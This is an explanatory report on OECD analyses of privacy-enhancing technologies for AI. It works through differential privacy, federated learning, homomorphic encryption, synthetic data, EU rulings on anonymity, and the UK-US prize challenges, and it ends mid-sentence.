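# The OECD's work on privacy-enhancing technologies and AI

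## The OECD working party and the privacy principles it applies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income democracies, which use it to compare policies and agree on common standards. It has worked on privacy since 1969, when it began to look at computing and cross-border data flows. That work now includes privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques that let people process, analyse or share data while keeping it confidential. A group of hospitals might use PETs to train one diagnostic AI model on all their patients' records without showing the records to each other. The OECD assessed the main techniques in a 2023 report, named them as a field for co-operation on AI in a 2024 paper, and covered the sharing of AI models in a 2025 report.

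None of these papers is binding. The OECD's Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member country that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which have no legal force but commit governments politically to do their best to follow them. The best-known text in this field, the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), commonly known as the OECD Privacy Guidelines, is a Recommendation. An analytical paper on technology has less authority than either. Officials can use its terms or copy a policy from it, but a favourable OECD assessment does not oblige any regulator to accept a technique.

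### Who drafts and who approves

The Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy is the OECD's main group on personal data, according to Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, which takes part in it. It assists the Digital Policy Committee, which approves papers in this field. The OECD created the group by splitting an older working party that covered both security and privacy, and it first met in November 2019. Steve Wood, a deputy commissioner at the United Kingdom's privacy regulator, became its chair that month, according to WiredGov's *ICO Deputy Commissioner appointed OECD working party chair* (2019).

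The Secretariat, the OECD's own staff, does much of the drafting, and the working party's share varies by document. The working party had a large share in the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council* (2021), a review of how countries had applied the Privacy Guidelines. Its delegates discussed three drafts before the committee approved the text.

The working party's role in the 2023 report on PETs, *Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, is less clear. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds (2023) wrote it, the first as a staff member and the second as an outside consultant from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the committee approved it on 27 February 2023. The foreword does not mention the working party, but a year later the OECD listed the report among the working party's own analyses.

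OECD Secretariat staff drafted *AI, Data Governance and Privacy* (2024) with Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris, under the OECD's working parties on privacy and AI governance. An expert group on AI, data and privacy, set up by the OECD in 2024, contributed advice. Its co-chairs came from Israel's privacy authority, a Singaporean government agency and an engineers' association. Calling any of the OECD papers discussed here "the working party's report" is therefore shorthand. The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that began outside the OECD's committees, has its own expert groups and is not named in any of the papers' forewords.

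### The eight principles

The Privacy Guidelines grew out of a seminar in 1974, a symposium in 1977 and an expert group under the Australian judge Michael Kirby. They have two aims, to protect individuals and to keep personal data flowing between countries, and the second explains why an economic organisation took up the subject. The 2013 revision added new duties, such as notice of security breaches, but left the eight basic principles as they were. Put as instructions to an organisation that holds personal data, they run roughly as follows:

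- Collection limitation: collect personal data within limits, by lawful and fair means, and where appropriate with the person's knowledge or consent.
- Data quality: hold data that are relevant to the purpose, and keep them as accurate, complete and current as that purpose requires.
- Purpose specification: state the purpose no later than the moment of collection, and keep later uses compatible with it.
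- Use limitation: do not disclose the data or use them for anything else unless the person consents or the law allows it.
- Security safeguards: take reasonable precautions against loss, unauthorised access, alteration and disclosure.
- Openness: let outsiders find out what kinds of personal data exist, what they are for and who is in charge of them.
- Individual participation: tell people on request what data you hold about them, in a form they can read, and correct or erase the data if they challenge them successfully.
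- Accountability: answer for compliance with the other seven.

It is hard to measure how much these principles have shaped law. For the 2021 review, 31 countries answered a questionnaire, 28 of them adherents to the Guidelines. All had privacy legislation, and all had a privacy enforcement authority (a public body that enforces such laws) or were setting one up. Adherents often called the Guidelines the bedrock of their national frameworks. But governments were describing their own laws, and a country may pass a privacy law for other reasons, such as membership of the European Union. The Guidelines' influence on the OECD's own later work is easier to see, because its papers use the eight principles as a checklist for technology.

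Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds found that PETs can help with collection limitation, use limitation and security safeguards, and to some extent with individual participation and accountability. They also found that PETs can conflict with data quality, because an organisation that computes on encrypted data may be unable to see what goes into its model and so may not notice records that are wrong or irrelevant. Their summary does not list purpose specification or openness among either the principles PETs support or those they conflict with. The omission matters because a technique can hide a patient's record without settling whether the hospital had any right to use it. They acknowledge that PETs cannot replace legal frameworks and have to operate within them.

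### From the user's tools to the organisation's

The first PETs that the OECD catalogued were tools that an internet user could install or subscribe to, and they had little to do with joint computation. Ministers meeting in Ottawa in 1998 had declared that they would encourage the use of PETs, and *Inventory of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs)* (Hall, 2002) described those then available. Lauren Hall was an executive of a software industry association. The working party of the day considered the inventory "an important contribution", though the foreword presents its views as Hall's and not necessarily the OECD's.

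Hall sorted the tools by where they were located. Personal tools, such as cookie managers, ad blockers and encryption software, ran on the user's computer. Web-based tools included anonymizers, which stood between the user and a website so that the site could not identify the user. Information brokers were companies that stored a person's data and released it on that person's instructions. The last group was network-based.

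The tools all relied on the user's choice. Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a proposed web standard, for example, a company described its privacy policy in a fixed vocabulary that software could read. The user entered preferences in the browser once. The browser then compared them with the company's policy each time the user requested a page, and displayed the page only if they matched. Hall reported that only one browser supported the standard and few sites had adopted it. Hall also reported that many people expected it to reach critical mass soon, but it never did.

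Hall also acknowledged practical problems with the other tools. Encryption products confused people, most users could not understand the contents of a cookie, and an anonymizer's own logs could reveal the browsing it was supposed to hide. Users had to know about the risk, find a tool, configure it properly and then trust whoever ran it.

After its 2021 review, the OECD left the Guidelines unrevised but recommended further analysis of PETs, along with regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which organisations test a technology with a regulator's guidance), certification schemes and transparency reporting. Countries and experts were particularly interested in how emerging PETs could help with data that cross borders. The Guidelines ask governments to keep restrictions on such flows proportionate to the risk, so a technique that lowers the risk also weakens the case for a restriction.

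The meaning of "PET" had changed by the time Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds took up the request. They provisionally define a PET as any digital tool or method that lets an organisation process and analyse data while keeping them confidential, and in some cases also intact and available. This definition covers both the privacy of the people described in the data and the commercial interests of the organisations that control the data. It no longer mentions users making informed choices, an idea that was prominent in 2002.

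The two authors give a legal and a technical reason for the change. In some jurisdictions, privacy regulation had relied on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree. As the weaknesses of that approach became clear, responsibility for protecting data moved from the individual to the organisation that processes it. Computing on encrypted data, which was in its infancy around 2000, had also advanced greatly, giving organisations a technical means of meeting that responsibility.

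The shift is not complete. The report divides the techniques into four groups: data obfuscation, encrypted data processing, federated and distributed analytics, and data accountability tools. The last group still includes products that give individuals control over their own data, though the report acknowledges that many people do not count these as PETs in the strict sense. It also notes that no definition of PETs has ever been universally accepted. In 2022, for example, the United Kingdom's regulator still included "empowering individuals" in its definition.

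### Two policy communities that worked apart

The 2024 paper connected this work to AI policy. It found that AI policy specialists and privacy policy specialists were answering the same questions separately, and it attributed this to the history of the two fields. Privacy specialists had worked for decades under established laws and tended to be cautious, sometimes without fully understanding the technical details of how AI developers use personal data. AI specialists were a newer network, keener on innovation and less experienced with regulation and its enforcement.

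The OECD's own arrangements may have contributed, since it has separate working parties and separate principles for privacy and AI. When adherents reviewed the Privacy Guidelines, they decided not to amend the basic principles to account for AI and left AI-specific matters to guidance under the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI.

The OECD offers its account of the two communities as a characterisation, not a survey finding, and calls its comparison of terms "preliminary". The practical concern about overlapping rules is easier to document, because privacy regulators acted before AI laws were in place. In March 2023, Italy's authority blocked OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban about a month later, after the company announced changes. If new AI laws are not co-ordinated with such enforcement, the OECD expects duplicated or conflicting requirements,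 which small firms would be least able to sort out.

AI and privacy specialists can misunderstand each other even when they use the same word, such as "fairness". In AI policy, it usually refers to outcomes for different groups, such as whether a face recognition system makes more errors for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. In privacy policy, it refers to whether an organisation was honest when it collected the data and has since used them as people would reasonably expect. Suppose the hospitals' diagnostic model is equally accurate for men and women, but the hospitals trained it on records that patients had provided for treatment, without telling anyone. An AI specialist could call the model fair, while a privacy specialist would object to how the hospitals trained it.

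PETs looked like common ground because they address a conflict that both sides recognise. Developers traditionally need large, representative datasets to make a model robust, while privacy law requires them to process no more personal data than necessary. Techniques that need less data, or that process data in protected ways, can reduce this conflict. The drafters make this point cautiously and ask for more analysis. In *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, a blog post about the paper, OECD staff describe PETs as promising "while not foolproof".

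The executive summary links PETs to the explainability of AI algorithms, but this claim is weak. The later chapters do not show how hiding data would make a model easier to explain, and they cite contrary research in which some methods for explaining a model made privacy attacks on it easier.

People in AI policy often use "privacy" narrowly, according to the drafters, to mean the risk that personal data leak from a dataset or that someone infers them from a model. PETs address that risk, which gives the two communities another reason to meet here, but it also limits what they can achieve by doing so. Privacy specialists include much more under the word, such as purpose, transparency and the right to challenge a decision, and the drafters warn against treating privacy as a box to tick. A developer could adopt every technique on the OECD's list and still have most of those questions to answer.

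### What a jointly trained model can expose

Even leakage in the narrow sense takes two forms, and the hospitals show why a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Suppose that three hospitals want a model that estimates whether a spot on a lung scan is cancerous. A very simple one might compute a score:

score = w₁ × (size of the spot) + w₂ × (age of the patient)

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values. The computer starts with arbitrary ones, scores a past patient whose diagnosis the doctors already know, and measures the error. It then adjusts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

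new w = old w − (step size) × (rate at which the error grows as w grows)

It repeats this over thousands of patients until the errors stop shrinking. A real diagnostic model may have millions of parameters, but it is trained the same way. Data from more patients generally produces better parameter values, which is why the hospitals want to work together.

Input privacy means keeping the data that go into a computation hidden from those who run it. Copying all the scans to one server, the obvious method, does not provide this, because whoever runs the server can read every patient's record.

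Output privacy means keeping the result of a computation from revealing individual records. The finished model contains parameters rather than scans, but the scans determined the parameters' values and may have left traces in them. The OECD cites research suggesting that an outsider can in some cases infer with high accuracy whether a particular person's data helped to train a model, even after the database owner has deleted that data. If the hospitals trained their model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's data was used would reveal that person's diagnosis.

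Encrypting the scans and adding noise to the model protect against different risks. If the hospitals train on encrypted scans and get exactly the same parameters as they would without encryption, the model reveals just as much about the patients. Adding random noise to the finished parameters blurs the traces of individual patients, but the server's operator has already seen the unencrypted scans.

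The OECD sometimes uses the term "output privacy" more loosely. In a background note for a May 2024 workshop held with the United Kingdom and Estonia, the OECD (2024) says that secure multi-party computation improves output privacy. This protocol lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The OECD's reason is that the partial results contain no information individually until the parties combine them. This keeps the intermediate steps secret, but all the parties can still inspect the combined result, which may still identify a patient.

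Developers who want both protections have to combine techniques. The same note describes how Apple trained the voice recognition in its assistant, Siri. Each iPhone trained a local copy of the model on its owner's voice and sent only the resulting parameters to Apple, so the recordings stayed on the phone. The phone also added noise during training to make it harder to identify the speaker from the parameters.

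## The 2023 report's assessment of the techniques

Combining PETs, as Apple does with local training and added noise, is common because one PET rarely covers every risk. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds, who compare PETs to ingredients combined in a dish, review 14 of them in their 2023 report. They wrote for policy makers and privacy enforcement authorities, and describe the report as a high-level overview. They judged maturity from published research and examples of use, without a common scale, so "early stages" or "widely deployed" can mean different things for different techniques.

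### Fourteen techniques in four groups

The authors sorted the techniques by how they protect data, and hoped that the groups would hold up as technology changed.

| Group | Techniques | Maturity in the 2023 report | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data obfuscation | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation, synthetic data, differential privacy, zero-knowledge proofs | Anonymisation and pseudonymisation in wide use; differential privacy at scale in few organisations; zero-knowledge proofs at an early stage | Outsiders may still re-identify people |
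| Encrypted data processing | Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, private set intersection, trusted execution environments | Homomorphic encryption mostly at small scale, multi-party computation slightly ahead; large-scale uses of private set intersection; trusted execution environments built into many devices | High computing cost; results can leak |
| Federated and distributed analytics | Federated learning, distributed analytics | Federated learning in wide use for predictive text; distributed analytics spreading in health research | Needs reliable connections; updates can leak |
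| Data accountability tools | Accountable systems, threshold secret sharing, personal data stores | Mostly pilots and narrow uses | Often not considered PETs in the strict sense |

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that someone with the right information can reverse. Private set intersection lets two organisations find the customers they share without showing each other the rest. Threshold secret sharing locks data until a set number of key holders agree to open it. Accountable systems attach rules to data and track whether users follow them.

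The report places zero-knowledge proofs in its first group, obfuscation, but they don't fit its definition. These proofs let a person show a website that they are over 18 without disclosing a date of birth. The report defines obfuscation as altering data, by adding noise or removing identifying details, and a zero-knowledge proof does neither. It is a cryptographic exchange between a prover and a verifier, and *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of PETs in AI, lists it with the other cryptographic methods. The misclassification does little harm, since the OECD's overview table gives these proofs their own row and lists a limitation specific to them.

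The OECD has since reclassified secure multi-party computation. Its workshop note of May 2024, 14 months after the report, put the technique under federated and distributed analytics. That is defensible, as the protocol needs several parties. But the OECD's table gives most limitations by group, so the limitations listed for the technique changed with the move, although the protocol had not. In 2023 they concerned data cleaning, results that leak information and the computing power required. In 2024 they concerned reliable connections and the disclosure of information about models. An official who read only the 2024 row would miss the warning about leaks. The 2023 report illustrates that risk with two people who use the protocol to find the higher of their salaries. The one who earns less learns exactly what the other earns.

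### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what people can learn about an individual by comparing published statistics. Suppose a hospital publishes a monthly count of the lung cancer patients in its database. Without differential privacy, anyone who knows that only one person has joined the database since the last count can compare the two counts to work out whether that person has lung cancer.

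Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an update of their 2006 paper that introduced the idea, give the formal definition. Take two databases, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains one additional person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

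If ε is 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as likely with a patient's record as without it. An outsider who starts out 50% sure that the record is there can therefore end up at most about 62% sure.

To meet the definition, the hospital first works out the sensitivity of its calculation, which is the most that one person can change the true answer. For a count this is 1. It then draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, and adds it to the count:

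scale of the noise = sensitivity / ε = 1 / 0.5 = 2

standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

If the true count is 1,000, the hospital might publish 997 or 1,002, and the error hardly matters. If the count is 3, as it might be for a rare cancer, the noise is about as large as the count, and the published number would be zero or negative about one time in nine.

Privacy loss also adds up across releases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the ε values sum, so a year of monthly counts at 0.5 each gives a total of 6, and the guaranteed limit on the ratio rises from 1.65 to about 400. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds do not discuss this total, which is one of the first things a regulator would need to ask about.

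The report describes differential privacy as making small changes to the raw data, which is only one way to achieve it. In randomised response, an old survey method, each patient's yes-or-no answer enters the database either unchanged or flipped. For ε = 0.5, it must enter unchanged about 62% of the time. An analyst can correct for the flips on average, but with 10,000 patients the estimated count has a standard deviation of about 198, compared with 2.8 when the hospital adds noise once to the finished count at the same ε. In exchange for the extra error, patients don't have to trust the hospital with their true answers.

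*Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2017), a primer for non-technical readers, explains that differential privacy is a property of the computation and not just of its output. Readers can't tell whether the hospital's published figure of 1,002 is differentially private unless they know how the hospital produced it. The OECD report quotes a sound definition along these lines, but in an endnote.

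The looser wording could mislead an official about how well differential privacy protects stored data. The report suggests that the technique makes stolen data harder to link to a person with confidence. That is true if the stored records contain the noise, but if the hospital adds noise only to what it publishes, a thief gets the original records. Slides from 2023 on a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, list this among the technique's hazards.

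The report found that differential privacy was well developed in academia but that few organisations had deployed it at scale, and that there were no agreed norms for how much noise is enough. Its assessment of the technique's maturity is now dated. When NIST issued its final guidelines in March 2025, it called differential privacy "a relatively mature technology" that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau had deployed successfully. But there are still no agreed norms for noise. The guidelines help organisations evaluate a vendor's promises, but co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer" to balancing privacy against usefulness. He added that small groups may need more noise, although noise distorts their figures the most.

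### Federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own records and returns the new parameters. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends the result back for another round. Suppose that one hospital has 300 records and arrives at 0.4 for some parameter, while another has 100 records and arrives at 0.8:

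(300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.8) / 400 = 0.5

A plain average would give 0.6, and each patient at the smaller hospital would count three times as much as each patient at the larger one.

No scan leaves either hospital, but the updates are calculated from the scans, and the server can sometimes reverse the calculation. For example, a hospital might add a constant term b to the lung model, which scores patients by spot size and age, and train it for one step on a single 64-year-old patient with a 12-millimetre spot. If the hospital uses squared error, as is usual, each parameter changes by a common factor c times its input. So w₁ changes by 12c, w₂ by 64c and b, whose input is 1, by c. The server can then recover 12 and 64 by dividing the changes in w₁ and w₂ by the change in b.

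Training on many patients at once makes it harder to recover individual records from the updates, but attackers have other methods. In one that Oualha describes, the attacker invents records, computes the updates they would produce, and adjusts the records until those updates match the real ones. The invented records then resemble the real records.

Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds sometimes call the updates that leave the hospital "summary statistics", which understates how much information they contain, since an update can have as many numbers as the model has parameters. They do recognise that updates can leak information. They cite attacks that recover training data, and suggest protecting the updates with homomorphic encryption or secure multi-party computation. Oualha gives much the same account two years later.

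The 2023 report's description of federated learning as "widely deployed" needs some qualification. It rests on predictive text, where a company such as Google can run the same software on every phone. Hospitals keep records in different formats and must convert them to a common one before they can train a model together. The report mentions this obstacle in its discussion of distributed analytics, in which analysts send their software to the data.

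### Homomorphic encryption

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate. With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts its data, a server calculates on the encrypted values, and the hospital decrypts the answer. A toy version, far too weak for real use, shows how this is possible. Let the hospital's secret key be 10,007. To encrypt a number below 100, the hospital adds a random multiple of 100, which serves as noise, and a random multiple of the key:

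3 + 200 + (7 × 10,007) = 70,252

5 + 400 + (12 × 10,007) = 120,489

The server receives only the two large numbers, adds them and returns 190,741. The hospital divides this by 10,007, which leaves a remainder of 608. It then removes the noise by keeping only the last two digits, which gives the answer, 8.

Multiplication shows why these schemes need so much computation. Without the multiples of the key, the two values are 203 and 405, and their product is 82,215. That is larger than the key, so the division leaves a remainder of 2,159, and the hospital reads 59 instead of 15 because the noise has grown too large. Real schemes tolerate more noise, but as Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cachemir*, an encrypted value still supports only a limited number of operations. The server must then reset the noise by "bootstrapping", which takes a lot of computation. It also works with polynomials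 that have tens of thousands of coefficients, where an ordinary program would handle plain numbers. And because these schemes essentially add and multiply, programmers have to approximate the other functions in a neural network.

Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds concluded that homomorphic encryption made sense only where the privacy benefit justified the extra computation, and that most applications were small. Their description of the scale is now out of date. In October 2024 Apple described using the technique in production to help iPhone owners search their photos. Apple's 2025 slides also list caller identification and business information in Mail as uses, and give tens of thousands of queries a second as a practical requirement. According to *CHEHAB RL* (2026), Microsoft's Edge browser uses homomorphic encryption to check passwords against collections of leaked ones.

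These services all look something up in a database, which takes far less computation than running a large AI model. For neural networks, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) estimates that one practical system needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing resources of the same calculation without encryption. The gap is closing quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text in 24.6 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system on the same type of chip. With eight newer processors, it took 4.94 seconds.

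They also processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in 22 to 41 seconds on eight processors. Generating a reply is slower. Yu and colleagues report just under 100 seconds per output token from the same model, so an answer of 100 tokens could take nearly three hours. This is too slow for a chatbot, though a hospital might accept such a delay for a single diagnosis.

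Specialized hardware may reduce the computational burden further. In March 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip that runs these computations about 5,000 times faster than its best general-purpose processors, according to The Stack. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls it a proof of concept and notes that there is little encrypted work for it to do yet. The OECD report's assessment of the computational burden therefore still holds for large models but mostly no longer applies to simple searches.

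### Synthetic data

To make synthetic data, a hospital fits a statistical model to its real records. The model might capture the share of patients in each age group, the range of spot sizes at each age, and how often a spot of a given size turned out to be cancer. The hospital then creates each artificial patient by drawing an age from the model, then a spot size that fits the age, then a diagnosis that fits both. It can also replace only the most identifying columns, such as age or address, with synthetic values and keep the rest.

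The more closely synthetic data fits the source data, the less privacy it offers. A crude model loses the relationships that researchers want to study, but a very detailed one may reproduce unusual patients. If the only 97-year-old in the database had a rare cancer, a detailed model may produce 97-year-olds with that cancer, and a neighbour could guess whose record was used. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds accept that synthetic data can reduce privacy risk, but warn that outsiders can still re-identify people. As with a trained model, an attacker may also be able to infer that someone's record was in the source data.

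The hospital can limit this by fitting the model under differential privacy, though this reduces accuracy. Dwork and colleagues prove that a dataset released once with this protection must answer some questions less accurately than others unless the database is enormous. The OECD hopes that analysts can reach the same statistical conclusions from synthetic records as from real ones, but given this result, they may do so only for the questions that the generator's designers had in mind.

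The report's overview table also lists "amplified bias", in particular for synthetic data, without explaining it. Such bias can arise, for example, when a group is small. If 20 of a hospital's 2,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority, the generator has little evidence about them and may fill the gaps with patterns from the majority. If the hospital then generates 10,000 synthetic minority patients, the dataset will look balanced but contain no more information about that group than the original 20 records. A diagnostic model trained on it could repeat the generator's mistakes with more confidence.

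The OECD's 2024 note describes a commercial success in which Provinzial, a German insurer, trained a recommendation system on synthetic data and saved more than three months that it would have spent evaluating privacy risks. This is good evidence that synthetic data is convenient, but weaker evidence that it protects privacy, because skipping the evaluation is safe only if the synthetic records do protect customers.

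### The privacy principles and the problem of data quality

The 2024 note's most concrete examples of how PETs support privacy principles concern collection limitation. Federated learning reduces the data an organisation collects centrally, synthetic data reduces the need for real records in testing and research, and differential privacy limits the precision of the data an organisation collects or shares. PETs offer less support for individual participation. Someone who keeps records in a personal data store can combine it with threshold secret sharing, so that no organisation can open them alone. But the OECD doubts that PETs can do much about information already in a trained model, so the right to have data erased remains hard to apply to AI.

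Encrypted processing can conflict with data quality because it hides errors from analysts. Suppose one hospital records spot sizes in centimetres and the others in millimetres. An analyst who could read the records would notice within minutes, but one who receives only encrypted values would not, and the model would learn that tiny spots are dangerous. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds point out that analysts normally spend considerable time cleaning data, and that with encrypted processing whoever submits the data has to do all the cleaning beforehand.

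They attribute the problem to encrypted processing, but federated learning has it too, since the server never sees the hospitals' records. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial remedy. Oualha notes that they can show that a model's training data were valid without revealing the data. A hospital might prove that every spot size lies between 1 and 100 millimetres, which would catch many unit errors. Such a proof cannot show that a plausible number is the right one for the patient, and under the data quality principle, data should be accurate as well as plausible.

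The need for a legal framework is one reason the 2023 report denies that PETs are a "silver bullet". The report adds that PETs do not necessarily correct bias in the original data and cannot guarantee the security of the wider computer systems around them. It also says that most of the 14 techniques do nothing about harm to groups, which can follow from a correct and properly protected result. An example from Dwork and colleagues illustrates this kind of harm. A differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and an outsider who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. An insurer could then charge her more, yet her privacy is intact under the definition of differential privacy because the outsider would have reached the same conclusion if she had stayed out of the study.

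## The 2023 report's survey of law and policy, and the public trials

Hospitals that pick a suitable PET still have to find out whether a regulator will accept it. In 2022 the OECD sent its members and partner countries a questionnaire about their rules, and Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds used the replies in their chapter on law and policy. The chapter takes its examples mainly from 13 countries and the European Union, but does not list who answered. Governments were again describing their own rules, so the survey is better evidence of which rules exist than of how regulators apply them.

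### How privacy laws cover PETs

The main privacy laws of Australia, Korea and the United Kingdom do not regulate PETs specifically, but organisations use PETs to meet more general duties. Respondents most often cited the duty of "data protection by design and by default" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This duty requires organisations to build safeguards into their systems and, by default, process only the personal data needed for each purpose. Federated learning could help hospitals show that they have met this duty. However, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national regulators, has advised that using a PET is not automatically enough to meet it.

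Rules on de-identification can matter more, because privacy laws generally do not apply to anonymous data. US health law gives a hospital two ways to de-identify records. It can remove 18 types of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, or it can have an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. Security rules can also give companies a reason to use a technique. In Japan, a company does not have to report a leak of encrypted data if a suitable body has verified the encryption method and the company has managed the keys properly, for example by storing them separately.

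The American list and the Japanese exemption let an organisation know in advance how the law will treat it, but they concern the old methods of deleting details and securing files. Korea's 2022 guidelines name newer methods, including differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, as tools for pseudonymising data. This helps less than it could because many countries still treat pseudonymised data as personal, and the hospital's other duties continue.

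Some laws give duties to regulators. France's regulator has had a statutory duty since 2016 to promote PETs, particularly encryption, and Korea's is responsible for supporting privacy technology. A regulator can do this through advice or prizes without ruling that a technique is good enough.

### Why regulators rarely approve a technique

Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds found that regulators tend not to say definitively whether a given PET meets a given legal requirement. Their example is the transfer of personal data abroad. Suppose one of the three hospitals is in another country and they use federated learning, so only model updates cross the border. Since updates can leak patients' records, the hospitals may have exported personal data, depending on how well they protect the updates. A regulator that approved federated learning in general would also approve versions that leak.

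The 2023 report attributes the regulators' reluctance to the pace of change, which makes it difficult to validate any specific solution. This explanation is convincing for software and for attacks on it, but less so for differential privacy, which has had a formal definition since 2006 but for which regulators lack an agreed value of ε.

Because of this uncertainty, each adopter has to make its own legal case, which takes time and money. The three months of privacy evaluation that Provinzial avoided give some idea of the delay. In 2022 the White House's science office listed financial cost, limited expertise and perceived risks among the reasons PETs had not spread widely. It also cited the need for more research and the lack of solutions that work across different uses, and clearer rules would not remove those last two obstacles.

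The 2023 report recommends that regulators judge a PET by the privacy it achieves rather than by the process of using it. European regulators have since moved in that direction.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. If the hospitals' finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and they can share it much more easily. The EDPB's reply, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), gives no general answer but sets out a test for regulators to apply case by case.

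The likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The test covers every individual, so a model that protects 9,999 patients but reproduces the record of one with a rare disease would fail. A model might pass while only hospital staff can use it but fail once the hospital publishes it.

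Input privacy does little to meet this test, because the finished model can leak just as much. Differential privacy is more relevant, and the EDPB tells regulators to check whether developers have used such techniques. But no single measure is decisive, and the board gives no value for ε, so a hospital that trained its model at ε = 0.5 could not tell from the opinion whether a regulator would consider the remaining risk insignificant.

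Developers also have to document their safeguards and test their models against attacks. If the documentation does not show that a developer took effective measures, a regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. The board warns that a model that withstands a test is known to resist only the attacks tried. Researchers keep devising stronger ones. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, a 2026 paper by de Carvalho Bertoli set in a NIST exercise on genomic data, combines seven estimators into a single attack that infers whose records a federated model was trained on.

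If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation. The secretariat of the EDPB (2025) cautioned in slides for a later webinar that "the bar is high" for anonymity.

The opinion could also make it harder to justify training on patients' real records as synthetic data improves. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that covers only processing necessary for their purpose. The EDPB does not regard processing as necessary if the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that does not involve personal data.

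### When coded data stop being personal

The EU's highest court dealt with a related question in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that arose from the failure of Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles bank failures, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were due compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about the transfer, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

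On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient has no realistic way to identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data can identify them, so the SRB had to notify them whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

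The ruling suggests that a cloud company holding a hospital's coded records, with no realistic way to decode them, might not be processing personal data. The hospital would still be processing personal data, and it would have to tell patients about the company before sending it anything. Chiara (2025) calls this a "relative approach" in the title of a case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*.

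The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR. EU bodies had disagreed about the answer. The official notice, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), lists the EDPB as supporting the supervisor and the European Commission as supporting the SRB. The court sent the case back to the lower court for a new decision.

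Neither the ruling nor the EDPB's opinion names a technique that guarantees compliance. The OECD's finding therefore still holds in the EU, though organisations now have a better idea of what they must prove.

### The UK-US prize challenges

Governments have also tested PETs in public trials. The largest described here is a pair of contests that the United Kingdom and the United States launched in July 2022, with a combined prize pool of $1.6 million. Teams had to build federated learning systems that protected both the input data and the finished model. The tasks were to spot suspicious international payments and to forecast each person's risk of infection in a pandemic.

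The contests had three phases. In the first, judges chose 12 winning papers from 76 entries, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. In the second, teams had about four months to turn their proposals into working software. They also had to submit a centralised version without privacy protection, so that judges could measure how much the protection reduced accuracy and increased computing time. In the third, "red teams" of privacy researchers attacked the finalists' systems.

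All the teams used artificial data instead of records of real customers or patients. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, created artificial transactions with the help of two banks and a synthetic data company. The University of Virginia simulated a population of more than seven million people and their daily contacts over nine weeks. Qi reports in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that seven US teams completed a system for the payments task and four for the pandemic task. All the top US teams used differential privacy, and most also used cryptography.

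Visa's research team, which won a special prize, had a neat way of combining them. In the payments task, the messaging network knew the details of each payment, but only the bank knew whether the account carried a warning flag. Visa's system worked in four steps:

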